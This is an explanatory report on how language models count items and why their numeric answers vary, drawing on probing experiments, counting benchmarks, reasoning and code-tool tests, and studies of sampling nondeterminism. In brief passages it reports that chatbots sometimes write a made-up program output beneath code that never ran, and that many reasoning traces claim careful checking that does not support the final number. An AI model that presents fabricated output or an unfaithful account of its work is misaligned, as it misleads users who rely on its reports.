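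When the list repeated a single item, the fifth item's values made the model answer "5" with almost 100% probability, and the ninth item's values made it answer "9" with 84% probability. Each item's values encoded its position in the count, and the last item's values encoded the total. Blanking out the last item's values lowered the probability of the correct answer by 95 percentage points, while blanking out the question lowered it by 3.

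In a further experiment, the values of the last two items in a list of six replaced those of the first two items in another list. The third item of the second list then carried the number 7 instead of 3, which showed that the count had continued from the inserted values.

For lists of different items, which are more like a list of names, the count quickly became less accurate further down the list. The fourth item gave "4" with a probability of 69%, but the sixth gave "5" more often than "6", and the ninth gave "9" only 12% of the time. Hasani and colleagues also found that the model used separators such as commas as a shortcut, which fits the effect of commas on Llama 3.2 3B.

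Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, did similar transplants on much longer lists of identical items, using six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They replaced the internal values of the last eight to twelve items with those from a list of a different length, without changing the text, and then added a few more items. For example, if a list of 30 received values from a list of 20 and then gained three items, a model continuing from the transplanted count would answer 23. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave exactly the answer expected from the transplanted count in 10 of 13 tests, gemma-4-26b in 9 of 20 and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18.

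In the same three models, shifting the running count at every item in the middle layers also shifted the answer, by 0.2 to 0.5 for every 1 the count was shifted. In the other three, the edit had almost no effect. Dai and Fan suggest that the count in those models may pass through layers they didn't test, or by a route their edit didn't affect.

Their results at the end of the prompt bear most on the probe studies. A linear probe could read the count there too, but when they changed the value it read, the answer stayed the same in almost all of about 1,500 trials across the six models. Tiny edits don't explain this, since in one model an edit of twenty items covered 57% of the distance between the internal states for two real counts.

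Copying all the last-layer values from a prompt with a different count did transfer that prompt's answer, or at least its first token, in 20 of 20 trials for each model. So the answer depends on the values at that position, but not on the part the probe reads. Ait Hou and colleagues took their readings at the same kind of position. Their models and lists were different, so this result may not apply to them, but it makes it risky to treat a high probe score there as evidence that the model could have given the correct answer.

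### When the list is too long

Dai and Fan also probed lists beyond each model's counting capacity, the length up to which it gives the exact count more than half the time. Below that length, the best probe's rounded reading matched the exact count in 69% to 96% of cases. On lists up to a quarter longer than the capacity, it matched in at most 11% of cases, less often than the models' own answers did.

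In the earliest layer tested, the reading still partly tracked the length of the list in five of the six models. It rose by 0.32 to 0.51 for each extra item, where a perfect reading would rise by 1. In the last layer of all six models, the reading fell as the list got longer.

This appears to contradict the table above, in which the true count is nearly always readable behind a wrong answer, but differences between the tests could explain much of the disagreement. Ait Hou and colleagues used lists of at most 15 items, so their probes had only 13 lengths to tell apart, and they fitted and tested the probes on the same range of lengths. Dai and Fan fitted their probes on lists the models could count and then applied them to longer ones. Doing the same with the Qwen 32B probe brought it down to zero, even though a probe fitted on the longer lists as well had worked. Dai and Fan's result therefore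 shows that the scale that works on shorter lists fails beyond the boundary, but it doesn't rule out that the exact count is there in some other form.

Work on images suggests that the scale extends further. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* used artificial pictures of Go boards. It found that probes of the models' image-processing part could still separate quantities well beyond the training range, where the models' own counting fails.

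Dai and Fan also scattered a target item among other items so that they could vary the count and the length of the text independently. The models answered correctly only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled easily in uniform lists. New probes could read count and length separately, which is evidence that the models represent more than the length of the prompt. But the probes that had worked on uniform lists failed here, so they had not been reading a general count of items.

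The probes had only a modest advantage over the models in this harder test. The new probes gave the exact count 19% to 29% of the time. They were more accurate than the model's own answers in three of the six models, by 3 to 16 points, and less accurate in the other three. They were within one item of the correct count 43% to 86% of the time. When the task involves more than measuring a uniform row, a probe mostly finds a good estimate inside these models rather than the exact count.

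### What "it knew" can mean

A chatbot always has the information it needs to count correctly, because the list is in the conversation. The probes show that the network has also gathered information about the count into the values at a single position, where a weighted sum can extract it. For short lists of common words, this was true of most wrong answers in all seven models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested.

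When people say that someone knew the answer, they usually also mean that the person could have given it. Llama 3.2 3B meets something like that standard for ten apples, since commas were enough for it to give the right number. So do the models that counted correctly after writing the items out. But writing the items out gives a model new text to work from, so a correct answer afterwards doesn't show that the model already had the count.

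The logit lens shows the right digit ahead in the middle layers of some models, but the calculation continues through the late layers, so this lead doesn't mean the model had settled on that digit. "It knew but said otherwise" is therefore also misleading because it suggests that the model reached the right answer and then replaced it. When researchers removed the late interference, they usually got another wrong number. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a model withholds a count on purpose. A probe also can't show whether a model can report its own internal values, because the researchers read those values themselves.

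For the invented list of 47 names, even the modest version is doubtful. The list is far longer than those on which probes recovered the right count behind most wrong answers. Its items are also all different, and on lists like that the running count in Qwen 2.5 7B became imprecise after about five items. A similar model that answers "52" most likely holds a rough size somewhere in the forties or fifties, though no one has tested this exact case.

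None of these experiments examined the large commercial models behind ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Their developers could run the same tests, but outsiders can't access the models' internal values. The open models give only weak guidance about what happens at larger sizes. Qwen 2.5 72B made far fewer mistakes than the 32B version, and the probe still recovered the true count in 51 of its 59 errors, so the pattern persisted in the larger model. But models of similar size differed in almost everything else, including which wrong numbers they gave most often, whether a late-layer repair helped, and whether shifting the running count changed the answer. Because the open models vary so much, saying which of them a commercial chatbot resembles would be a guess.

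## How far can current models count, and do written reasoning and code help?

Anyone can test a commercial model by asking it to count something and checking the answer. Dai and Fan tested 205 models this way and paid only about $200 in access fees for the commercial ones.

### Rows of identical items

The prompt asked how many times "a" occurred in a row such as "a, a, a, a" and told the model to reply with only a number. The test began with one item and added one more each time, and a reply counted as right only if the number was exact. The models couldn't use tools, so they couldn't run code.

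The first wrong answer is a poor measure of a model's limit. Most models make one or two mistakes well before they lose count, and in 284 of the 296 measurements the model correctly counted a longer row after its first mistake. There are more measurements than models because Dai and Fan tested many models with reasoning both on and off. They therefore estimate counting capacity from all the answers in a measurement. For every possible cut between two lengths, they calculate the share of right answers on each side. The capacity is the cut that makes the observed answers most probable, provided the model is right more than half the time up to the cut and less than half the time beyond it.

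Suppose a model answers one question at each length from 1 to 100, and the best cut is at 60. It gets 58 of 60 right up to the cut (97%) and 4 of 40 right after it (10%). If the model had the same 62% success rate at every length, this exact record would be about 10<sup>19</sup> times less probable. The method accepts a cut only if that factor is larger than the number of lengths tested, here 100, so this model has a capacity of 60.

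A model with only a rough idea of the length can't get a high capacity by guessing. If it picked at random from four neighbouring numbers that included the right one, it would be right a quarter of the time, and its chance of being right at more than half of 49 lengths would be below one in a thousand.

### Where they lose count

The median capacity was 50 items, so 47 a's would be close to the limit for a typical model. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had a capacity of 2.

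Counting accuracy drops abruptly. In most cases, it fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth of the model's capacity. Claude Fable 5, with a capacity of 317, was still above 80% at 313 items but below 20% by 345.

Newer models aren't reliably better at counting. Claude Opus 4.6 could count to about 620, but Opus 4.7 only to about 157 and Opus 5 to between 132 and 179. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 reached 208 and GPT-5.6 Sol 94. GPT-6 was not tested. Dai and Fan point out that from 2023 to 2026 the median counting limit rose only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text a typical model can take in grew about 80-fold. However, the 2023 starting point is based on just four models. From 2024, the median roughly doubled, from 27 to 56, while the text limit grew about eightfold. Small differences between two models mean little, because measurements of the same model can differ by 20%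 to 30%.

Past the boundary, many wrong answers are off by a round amount. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 47 errors there, 32 of them exactly 100 too low. It made the same kind of mistake when writing the number in words, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297 items. When Dai and Fan asked only for the last digit, it was right 233 times out of 240, at lengths up to 479. So the model could track the units digit and still be off by a hundred. It reasons before it answers, so the error may have occurred during that reasoning. Other wrong answers repeated a round number whatever the true length, which fits the bias toward common numbers in earlier counting experiments.

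The capacity also depends on the row's format. Claude Sonnet 5 counted up to 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). The same change cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity from 370 to 42, but Gemini 3.7 Flash's only from 351 to 349. The number of tokens per item explains almost none of the difference between formats. But the models' ranking stayed mostly the same across formats. Across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models accounted for about three quarters of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale).

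A capacity of 50 therefore applies to counting identical items, without tools, in a particular format. This task is rather artificial, because few people ask a chatbot to count a's rather than names, words or letters.

### Names, words and letters

Recent models count short lists well. *The Position Curse* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models, counted sequences of up to 20 items with 78% accuracy at 2 billion parameters, 96% at 4 billion and 100% at 9 billion. The much larger Qwen 2.5 models that Ait Hou and colleagues tested made more errors on lists of at most 15 common words. The two tests used different prompts and items, so the improvement from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen3.5 may be smaller than it looks.

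Counting accuracy on longer lists of different items is harder to summarise because it can depend on what the items are. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) gave four models lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. Vertical bars separated the items, and no item appeared twice. OpenAI's o3 was 41 percentage points more accurate on its best type of item than on its worst. The gap was 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2.

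The paper's headline figure of over 40% therefore comes from one model. The test used only 20 lists per item type in each length range. With six types, some gap between the best and the worst would appear by chance, so the smaller gaps may mean nothing. The gap for o3 is too large to dismiss as chance. It stayed about the same when the prompt named the separator and when tags marked the start and end of every item, so it's unlikely that o3 just couldn't tell where items began and ended.

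Models that answer directly still make many mistakes with letters. *CharBench* (2025) tested models on four tasks involving the letters in words, and they averaged 50% accuracy. GPT-4o scored highest at 71%, about 20 points above the smaller GPT-4o mini. Counting a letter was the easiest task, though models still made many mistakes on it, and finding the position of a letter's first or last occurrence was harder. These models are now old, and this report has no good figure for how often the newest chatbots miscount letters.

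### Why writing the steps down helps

One way to count the r's in "cranberry" is to write each letter with the running total beside it: c 0, r 1, a 1, n 1, b 1, e 1, r 2, r 3, y 3. A model that writes this out doesn't have to produce the total in one step. At each step it has to find the next letter and decide whether to add one to the number it just wrote, and the last number is the answer.

Spelling the word out matters because it gives each letter its own token. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, written steps helped far more when letters were separated this way. A chatbot can still get the tally wrong after spelling the word correctly, as the one that counted three e's in "seventeen" instead of four did.

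Numbering the names on a list works the same way. The model writes "1. Amara Okafor", "2. Ben Castillo" and so on, so each line records the count so far. In tests by Ait Hou and colleagues, two of the models that often miscounted short lists became almost perfect when they wrote the items out first.

Shan and colleagues compared reasoning on and off in their harder task, in which a model counts records scattered through a long passage. They tested twelve pairs, usually the same model in two modes. Reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points over all the counts and passage lengths they tried, which went up to 20 records and 20,000 tokens.

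While Qwen3-8B was writing out its list, certain attention heads concentrated on the next record to be written instead of spreading their weight over all the records. Switching those heads off raised the rate at which the model failed to write the next record by 60 percentage points, compared with 10 points for randomly chosen heads. Once the list was complete, the model hardly relied on the passage. Its final count was still right 97% of the time when the researchers blanked out its internal values for the original records, but only 1% of the time when they blanked out those for the list. In Gemma-4-E4B, the corresponding figures were 70% and 15%.

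So in these models the final number came from the written list, and a record missing from it would normally be missing from the total too. This explains why reasoning helps less in long texts. If a model has a 2% chance of overlooking each item, it counts ten items correctly about 82% of the time (0.98<sup>10</sup>) but 47 items only 39% of the time. To count 47 correctly 95% of the time, it can miss no more than about one item in a thousand. With reasoning on, Gemma-4-E4B always counted five records correctly in a passage of 1,000 tokens. In passages of 20,000 tokens it was right 43% of the time, not much better than 33% with reasoning off.

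More reasoning doesn't necessarily improve a count. Ríos-García and colleagues found that o3's accuracy on lists barely changed across several levels of reasoning effort. o3 reasons at every level, so this result is consistent with the gains from turning reasoning on. The extra effort may also have gone into something other than numbering the items.

### When there is nothing to number

Reasoning did much less for rows of identical items. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, after checking from the number of tokens used that the setting had really taken effect. The median change in capacity was zero, and the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. These are some of the pairs:

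| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Capacity, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 445 | 404 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 102 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

The median change was zero, but several DeepSeek models that could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning could count 70 or more with it. Sixteen models hit their output limit before they clearly lost count, so Dai and Fan retested them with four times the limit. This raised the median change from zero to one item, though ten of the sixteen still hadn't reached a clear counting limit.

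Dai and Fan's explanation is that identical items give a written count nothing to refer back to. A model that has written "23. Priya Nair" can find that name in the original list and continue with the next one. But after writing "23. a", it can't find the twenty-third a in the row, because every a looks the same and finding the right one would already require the count.

Models can carry out long procedures when each step has its own piece of text to look up, because they can write down a result and continue from there. Claude Sonnet 5 loses count at about 90 identical items, but it could follow a chain of "this word points to that word" links, listed in shuffled order, for 299 steps. It could also apply 320 additions and subtractions in a row and get the right total.

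Dai and Fan also read 697 pieces of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer or none, using a language model to help sort them. In 247 of them, the model in effect counted its own output. It copied the row or wrote a numbered list, and its total depended on where the copy stopped. The copy stopped at a round number in 125 cases and ran past the true end in 96. One model numbered up to 1,000 before writing that it still needed to count "the actual string provided". Others correctly reasoned that there is one more item than there are commas, but used a number of commas they had never counted. In 140 cases the model recounted until it ran out of room, sometimes after finding and abandoning the right number.

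In 434 of the 697 cases, the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so missing steps could explain some of these cases. Even so, a long passage in which a model describes checking carefully is weak evidence that it actually counted.

### Counting across long documents

People also ask how many complaints a pile of customer messages contains, or how often something happens in a transcript. To answer, the model has to decide which items qualify before it can count them. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tests models on such questions, using short texts that a model has to sort into categories and transcripts of *Dungeons & Dragons* games for which fans had recorded every spell and dice roll. Most models scored below 50% on inputs of 128,000 tokens, even though a numerical answer earned partial credit for being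 close.

The main difficulty was finding the relevant entries and adding them up, not sorting the texts into categories. When the researchers put the correct category next to every text, scores rose by only 1 to 11 points.

Reasoning again helped within limits. A high reasoning setting improved the small GPT-5 nano on shorter inputs but made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens. The researchers suggest that the model has enough room to label every entry in writing when the input is short. On long inputs, some models started labelling the entries but never finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given 256,000 tokens of short texts, returned no answer to 64% of the questions because it had used up its token allowance on reasoning.

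GPT-5.2 refused more often, describing the task as impossible or intractable. It attempted 32% of the questions at that length and got 53% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right. GPT-5 therefore gave more than twice as many correct answers, but also about three times as many wrong ones. The refusals might be better for someone who needs a reliable number.

### Letting code do the counting

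Counting is very easy for an ordinary program. For the list of 47 names, a few lines of Python, a common programming language, are enough:

```python
text = """Amara Okafor
Ben Castillo
...
Yusuf Demir"""
names = [line for line in text.splitlines() if line.strip()]
print(len(names))
```

The three dots stand for the other 44 names, which the real code would have to contain. The fifth line splits the text into lines and drops the blank ones. The last line prints how many are left, which is 47. The computer goes through the lines one by one, so it would count 4,700 names just as accurately. For letters, `"cranberry".count("r")` gives 3, because the code counts characters rather than tokens.

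Many chatbots can write code like this, send it to a separate program to run, and base their reply on the result. When Ríos-García and colleagues told models to count their lists with Python, the models became more accurate but still made mistakes, even though a single line of code can solve the task.

The simplest failure is that no code runs. A chatbot can write the six lines above as ordinary text and then write "Output: 52" underneath, but that number is as much a prediction as it would be without the code. Some products or modes can't run code, and a chatbot that can may not do so for a question that looks easy.

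Code can also return a wrong count because the model miscopied the list. Unless the code can open the user's file, the model has to write the whole list into the code token by token. If it drops or adds items, the program will count the wrong list. Dai and Fan tested copying alone by having two models copy a row of identical items into a tool. One model copied perfectly up to 420 items and the other up to 448. Beyond those lengths, the first left out blocks of 50 to 200 items, while the second added as many as 475.

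A model should be able to copy a list of 47 different names much more reliably than 420 a's, because each name helps it keep its place. Ríos-García and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were better at reproducing a list with tags around the items than at counting the items. For long lists, attaching a file and having the code read it is safer, because the model doesn't have to copy the contents.

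The code can also run without errors and count the wrong thing. For a list of 47 names, the program above prints 48 if the list has a heading. Counting line breaks instead of lines gives 46, since the last line has no break after it. A program that removes duplicates also gives 46 if two people share a name. If each line has the form "Okafor, Amara" and the code splits the text at the commas, the 47 commas produce 48 pieces. Python also treats R and r as different characters, so `"Cranberry Relish".count("r")` gives 3 instead of 4. All of these wrong counts look believable.

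Some questions can't be reduced to an exact rule. When Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and let it run code on the game transcripts, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read the transcripts directly. Their system was simple, with at most five steps, so a better one might do well. But a program can count only the events it can identify, and recognising that a player has cast a spell requires reading the transcript.

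### What a user should be able to see

When a chatbot counts in writing, the user can check the count. For a list of names, each name should appear in the reply with its own number, and the last entry should be the last name on the user's list. If that entry is numbered 46, a name is missing, and comparing a few numbered names with the original list soon narrows down where. For a count of one letter in a word, the reply should spell out the word and keep a running total. Reasoning models may do this work in text the user never sees, so it's worth asking for the numbering in the reply itself.

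If the chatbot used code, the user should be able to open the code, the data it worked on, and the result it returned. If the chatbot also prints the first and last items with the total, the user can spot a stray heading and many copying errors. A code block in the reply doesn't prove that the code ran, because the chatbot may have written the supposed output itself.

Numbering a row of identical items proves very little, because nobody can match the twenty-third a in the reply to the twenty-third a in the original. Of the methods here, a user could reasonably trust only code that reads the original text directly.

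When a chatbot replies with only "52", the reader has no written reasoning or code to check. Asking it to number the names is still worthwhile, but this starts a new count and doesn't reveal how the chatbot arrived at 52.

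## Why does the same question get different numbers?

Suppose two people paste the same list of eleven items into the same chatbot, and one gets 12 while the other gets 11. The network may have calculated the same probabilities for both, since the random draw that follows can produce different answers. How often the answers differ depends on how widely those probabilities are spread, and the temperature setting changes that spread.

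### What temperature does to a number

A formula called softmax turns the network's scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities:

p(i) = e<sup>z(i)/T</sup> ÷ Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z(j)/T</sup>

Here z(i) is the score of token i, T is the temperature, e is about 2.718, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "12" scores 2.0, "11" scores 1.6, "13" scores 1.0, and everything else scores too low to matter. At temperature 1, the three terms are e<sup>2.0</sup> = 7.39, e<sup>1.6</sup> = 4.95 and e<sup>1.0</sup> = 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 15.06, gives probabilities of 49%, 33% and 18%. At temperature 0.5, dividing by T doubles the scores to 4.0, 3.2 and 2.0, and the same steps give 63%, 28% and 9%.

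Two separate runs at temperature 1 both give "12" 24% of the time (0.49 × 0.49), "11" 11% of the time, and "13" 3% of the time. They therefore agree 38% of the time and disagree about 62% of the time.

| Temperature | "12" | "11" | "13" | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 28% | 9% | 51% |
| 1 | 49% | 33% | 18% | 62% |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 65% |

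Temperature never changes which number is most likely. Lowering it makes this model answer twelve more consistently, whether or not twelve is correct. If the list has eleven items, the right answer comes up a third of the time at temperature 1 and almost never at 0.1. If the list had twelve items, the same change would make the model almost always right.

Many systems also remove unlikely tokens before drawing one. One common method, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens, using as few as it needs for their combined probability to reach a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 80% at temperature 1, "12" and "11" have a combined probability of 82%, so "13" is removed and the other two rise to 60% and 40%.

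*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the software makes the draw with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers from a starting value called a seed. In the example, a number below 0.49 would select "12", one from 0.49 to 0.82 would select "11", and anything higher would select "13". With the same seed and the same probabilities, the software would pick the same token again, but chatbot apps don't normally let users set the seed.

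### An early choice can decide the count

When a model writes out a chain of thought, the software makes a draw for every token, and any of those draws can change the final number. Suppose the list of 47 names has the heading "Guests", and the model numbers the lines, starting with "1. Amara Okafor" 70% of the time and "1. Guests" 30% of the time. If it makes no further mistakes, it ends at 47 in the first case and 48 in the second. The uncertainty is in how it numbers the first line, and by the time it states the total, it may put nearly all its probability on a single number, because it only has to repeat the last one it wrote.

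Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for forks like this in GPT-3.5, now a very old model. They had it write a solution, then at each token swapped in every alternative with a probability of at least 5%. After each swap, they had the model finish the text 30 times. In one maths word problem, the right answer, 21, was the most likely outcome at the start but disappeared partway through. Later on, the most likely final answer switched between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or a different small token.

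Such abrupt changes appeared in 27% of the solutions to maths problems of this kind and in none of the solutions to simple coin-flip puzzles. There were 30 problems of each type.

A fork can also change who gets counted. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives an example from Llama 3.2 3B's answers to a problem about a birthday party. After "There are 4 friends", the model's top-ranked next token was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the birthday host. When the researchers weakened the model's preference for common tokens, it produced a different token there and included the host. They altered the model instead of sampling from it, but the alternative token already ranked second or third before the change, so ordinary sampling should sometimes pick it too.

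The tokens at these forks often look trivial. In competition maths, *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) found that they were mostly plus and minus signs, equals signs, variables and single digits.

Many early reasoning errors don't affect the final answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that errors at an early step carried through to the answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors at a late step. In the other cases, the model corrected the error or reached its answer without depending on it. An early error has more steps left to affect, but the paper attributes part of the gap to differences in task difficulty. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy dropped substantially after researchers made a small change to a correct first step.

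### Why temperature zero isn't enough

A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero in the softmax formula, so software usually just takes the highest-scoring token every time. The same prompt still often gets different answers, even though removing the random draw should make them identical.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

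The differences start with rounding. Computers store a network's values with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, suppose a machine that keeps three digits has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then does the same again and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A forward pass contains an enormous number of additions like these.

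But this doesn't explain why the order would change between two runs. Many parts of a graphics chip work at the same time and may finish in a different order, and people often blame this for the change. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this isn't the reason, because the calculations in a normal forward pass don't depend on which part finishes first. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave exactly the same result every time.

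The order changes because providers process requests from many users together, in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes because that is faster. The same question can therefore get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. The number of other people's requests affects the scores, but their text does not.

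These differences are tiny, so they change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a very small Qwen model's token choices when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. Out of 32,640 choices, 62 changed, and in all of those the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran each text alone a second time, none changed.

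Batching changed 320 of the choices, or about 1%, in the compact bfloat16 format, but none in a 32-bit format, which keeps many more digits. Almost all the shifts in bfloat16 were 0.375 or smaller. In the worked example, "12" leads "11" by 0.4, so rounding in a model like this one would hardly ever change a direct answer at temperature zero. It would be much more likely to change the answer if the lead were 0.05.

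Rounding is more likely to change a long answer than a short one. If each token has a 1 in 500 chance of changing, a 500-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one change. Everything after that token then continues from a different text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from Llama 3.1 8B with and without batching. The two versions often matched for hundreds of tokens, but had very little in common after the first difference.

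Two different texts can still give the same number, just as both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace were true. But *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and change accuracy.

Rounding also matters a little at ordinary temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) ran prompts 50 times in different batches on four open-weight models. Token probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, because a small change in the score of a token that is far ahead makes almost no difference to its probability. When "11" and "12" have similar probabilities, both the random draw and rounding can therefore change the answer, although the draw usually has a much larger effect.

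### A fix, and what it costs

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected calculations so that they add numbers in the same order at every batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. However, the rewritten calculations are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix.

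LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work later the same month, announcing a version for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Gond and colleagues then measured how much the repeatable mode could slow text generation. A batch of eleven requests normally produced 931 tokens per second, but the whole batch slowed to 415 when one request required a repeatable answer.

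They instead propose generating text at full speed and then checking blocks of tokens with a fixed order of addition. If a token doesn't match, the system goes back to that token and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. They also suggest that the slowdown from the original fix may be why people mostly use repeatable output for debugging and testing.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained a model to leave a wider gap between its top two scores. On maths word problems, this reduced the share of solutions that batching changed from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

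None of these methods makes a count more accurate. If "12" has the highest score for a list of eleven items, a perfectly repeatable system will answer "12" every time.

### The same question may not be the same input

The model receives more than the question. Hydari and Iqbal list several ways a product can handle two apparently identical requests differently, and a fixed seed can't remove these differences.

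The product may use a different model than the user expects, as apparently happened when ChatGPT's voice mode counted the e's in "seventeen". It may also turn reasoning on for one request and off for another. That setting made a large difference to how far some DeepSeek models could count.

An update can have a similar effect. Newer models aren't always better at counting, so someone who repeats a question after the product switches to a newer model might get a worse answer without changing anything.

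The text the model receives can also differ. Companies usually put hidden instructions before the user's message, and some chatbots add notes about the user from earlier conversations. An instruction to keep answers short, for instance, could lead a model to skip the numbered list that would have given it the right count. Access to a tool for running code can matter even more.

These changes affect the probabilities themselves, whereas sampling only picks from them. When two people post screenshots of different answers to the same question, either could be the cause. Someone who wants to test sampling alone needs to use the same model and settings, turn off memory, and start a new chat for each attempt.

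### One photograph, more than 500 answers

The largest published test of repeated answers in recent work on food photographs concerns estimates rather than counts. People who take insulin often need to know how many grams of carbohydrate are in a meal, and some apps now use language models to estimate this from a picture. Diabettech's *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, published in April 2026, tested four models on 13 food photographs, with each photograph sent to each model more than 500 times. All 26,904 queries used the same prompt and the lowest randomness setting the models offered.

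In the worst case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates for a photograph of paella ranged from 55 to 484 grams of carbohydrate. For a person who takes one unit of insulin per 10 grams, those estimates would mean doses of 5.5 and 48.4 units, and an overdose of that size could be fatal. The study doesn't establish what caused the variation. The models' sampling may still have been partly random at the lowest setting, and rounding differences could have grown as the models wrote out their answers.

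Some of the variation may have started when the model identified the food. Gemini 3.1 Pro listed meat in a plain cheese sandwich in 17.4% of its answers. A model that lists an ingredient that isn't there may then include that ingredient's carbohydrate in the total.

The estimates for the sandwich also showed that a model can be consistent and wrong. According to the packet, its two slices of bread contained 40 grams of carbohydrate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both Gemini models put it at about 28 grams. Claude's 510 estimates varied by only 0.3%, and all were about 12 grams too low. GPT-5.4's estimates varied much more and were too high on average, at 74 grams.

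The prompt also asked the models for a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each food. In the table, variation is the standard deviation as a percentage of the average estimate, for the median photograph. A correlation of 0 means confidence and accuracy had no linear relationship.

| Model | Variation for one photograph | Average stated confidence | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.80 | −0.01 |
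| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 0.78 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 10.3% | 0.91 | −0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 0.91 | −0.14 |

The confidence scores barely helped to identify bad estimates. Claude's average error was 17.3 grams when it gave a confidence above 0.85, and 9.1 grams when it gave a lower one. The two Gemini models were the most confident and the least consistent.

This is a preprint by a single author. Sending a photograph 500 times shows precisely how the answers vary for that photograph, but 13 photographs are a small sample of what people eat. Only five of them had reference values from packet labels or weighed portions. The author didn't ask people to estimate the same meals, so the study can't show whether they would have done better. The answers are also estimates, so the spread for paella doesn't show how much answers vary for a list of names.

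### A second photograph of the same meal

A user who asks about the same meal twice may send a different photograph each time. *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management* (Wang, Lane and Waki, *JMIR Diabetes*, September 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 on 20 pairs of photographs, with the same meal in both photographs of a pair. The camera angle differed in half the pairs, and the position of the dishes differed in the other half. Each model was asked 60 times per photograph to estimate energy and five nutrients, with settings meant to prevent random variation.

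They then separated two sources of disagreement. If A and B are estimates from two photographs of one meal, the average squared difference between them is

(mean of A − mean of B)² + variance of A + variance of B.

Suppose the estimates for one photograph average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 4, and those for the other average 70 grams with a standard deviation of 3. If we take one estimate for each photograph, the mean squared difference between them is 125, of which 10² = 100 comes from the change of photograph and 4² + 3² = 25 comes from variation among estimates for the same photograph. The typical difference is the square root of 125, or about 11 grams. In this example, asking again about the same photograph would miss most of the disagreement.

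GPT-5.1's answers varied more overall than those of the older GPT-4o. They were about as consistent for a single photograph but changed more when the photograph changed. Both models' answers varied more for salt and fibre than for energy. Wang and colleagues suggest that salt and fibre leave few visible clues, so the models have to rely more on what is likely in general.

The study didn't compare any estimates with the true values, so it can't show which model was more accurate. Two of its three authors also own shares in a start-up that wants to sell this technology. Still, the study adds something that Diabettech couldn't measure, because Diabettech repeated identical photographs. Diabettech's figures may therefore understate how much an app's estimates would vary if someone photographed the same meal twice.

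### What repeated asking can reveal

If five new chats give five different numbers for the same list, the user knows without counting that at least four are wrong. In the worked example at temperature 1, five attempts would produce at least two different numbers 97% of the time, so a few repeats are usually enough to show that a model spreads its probability this widely.

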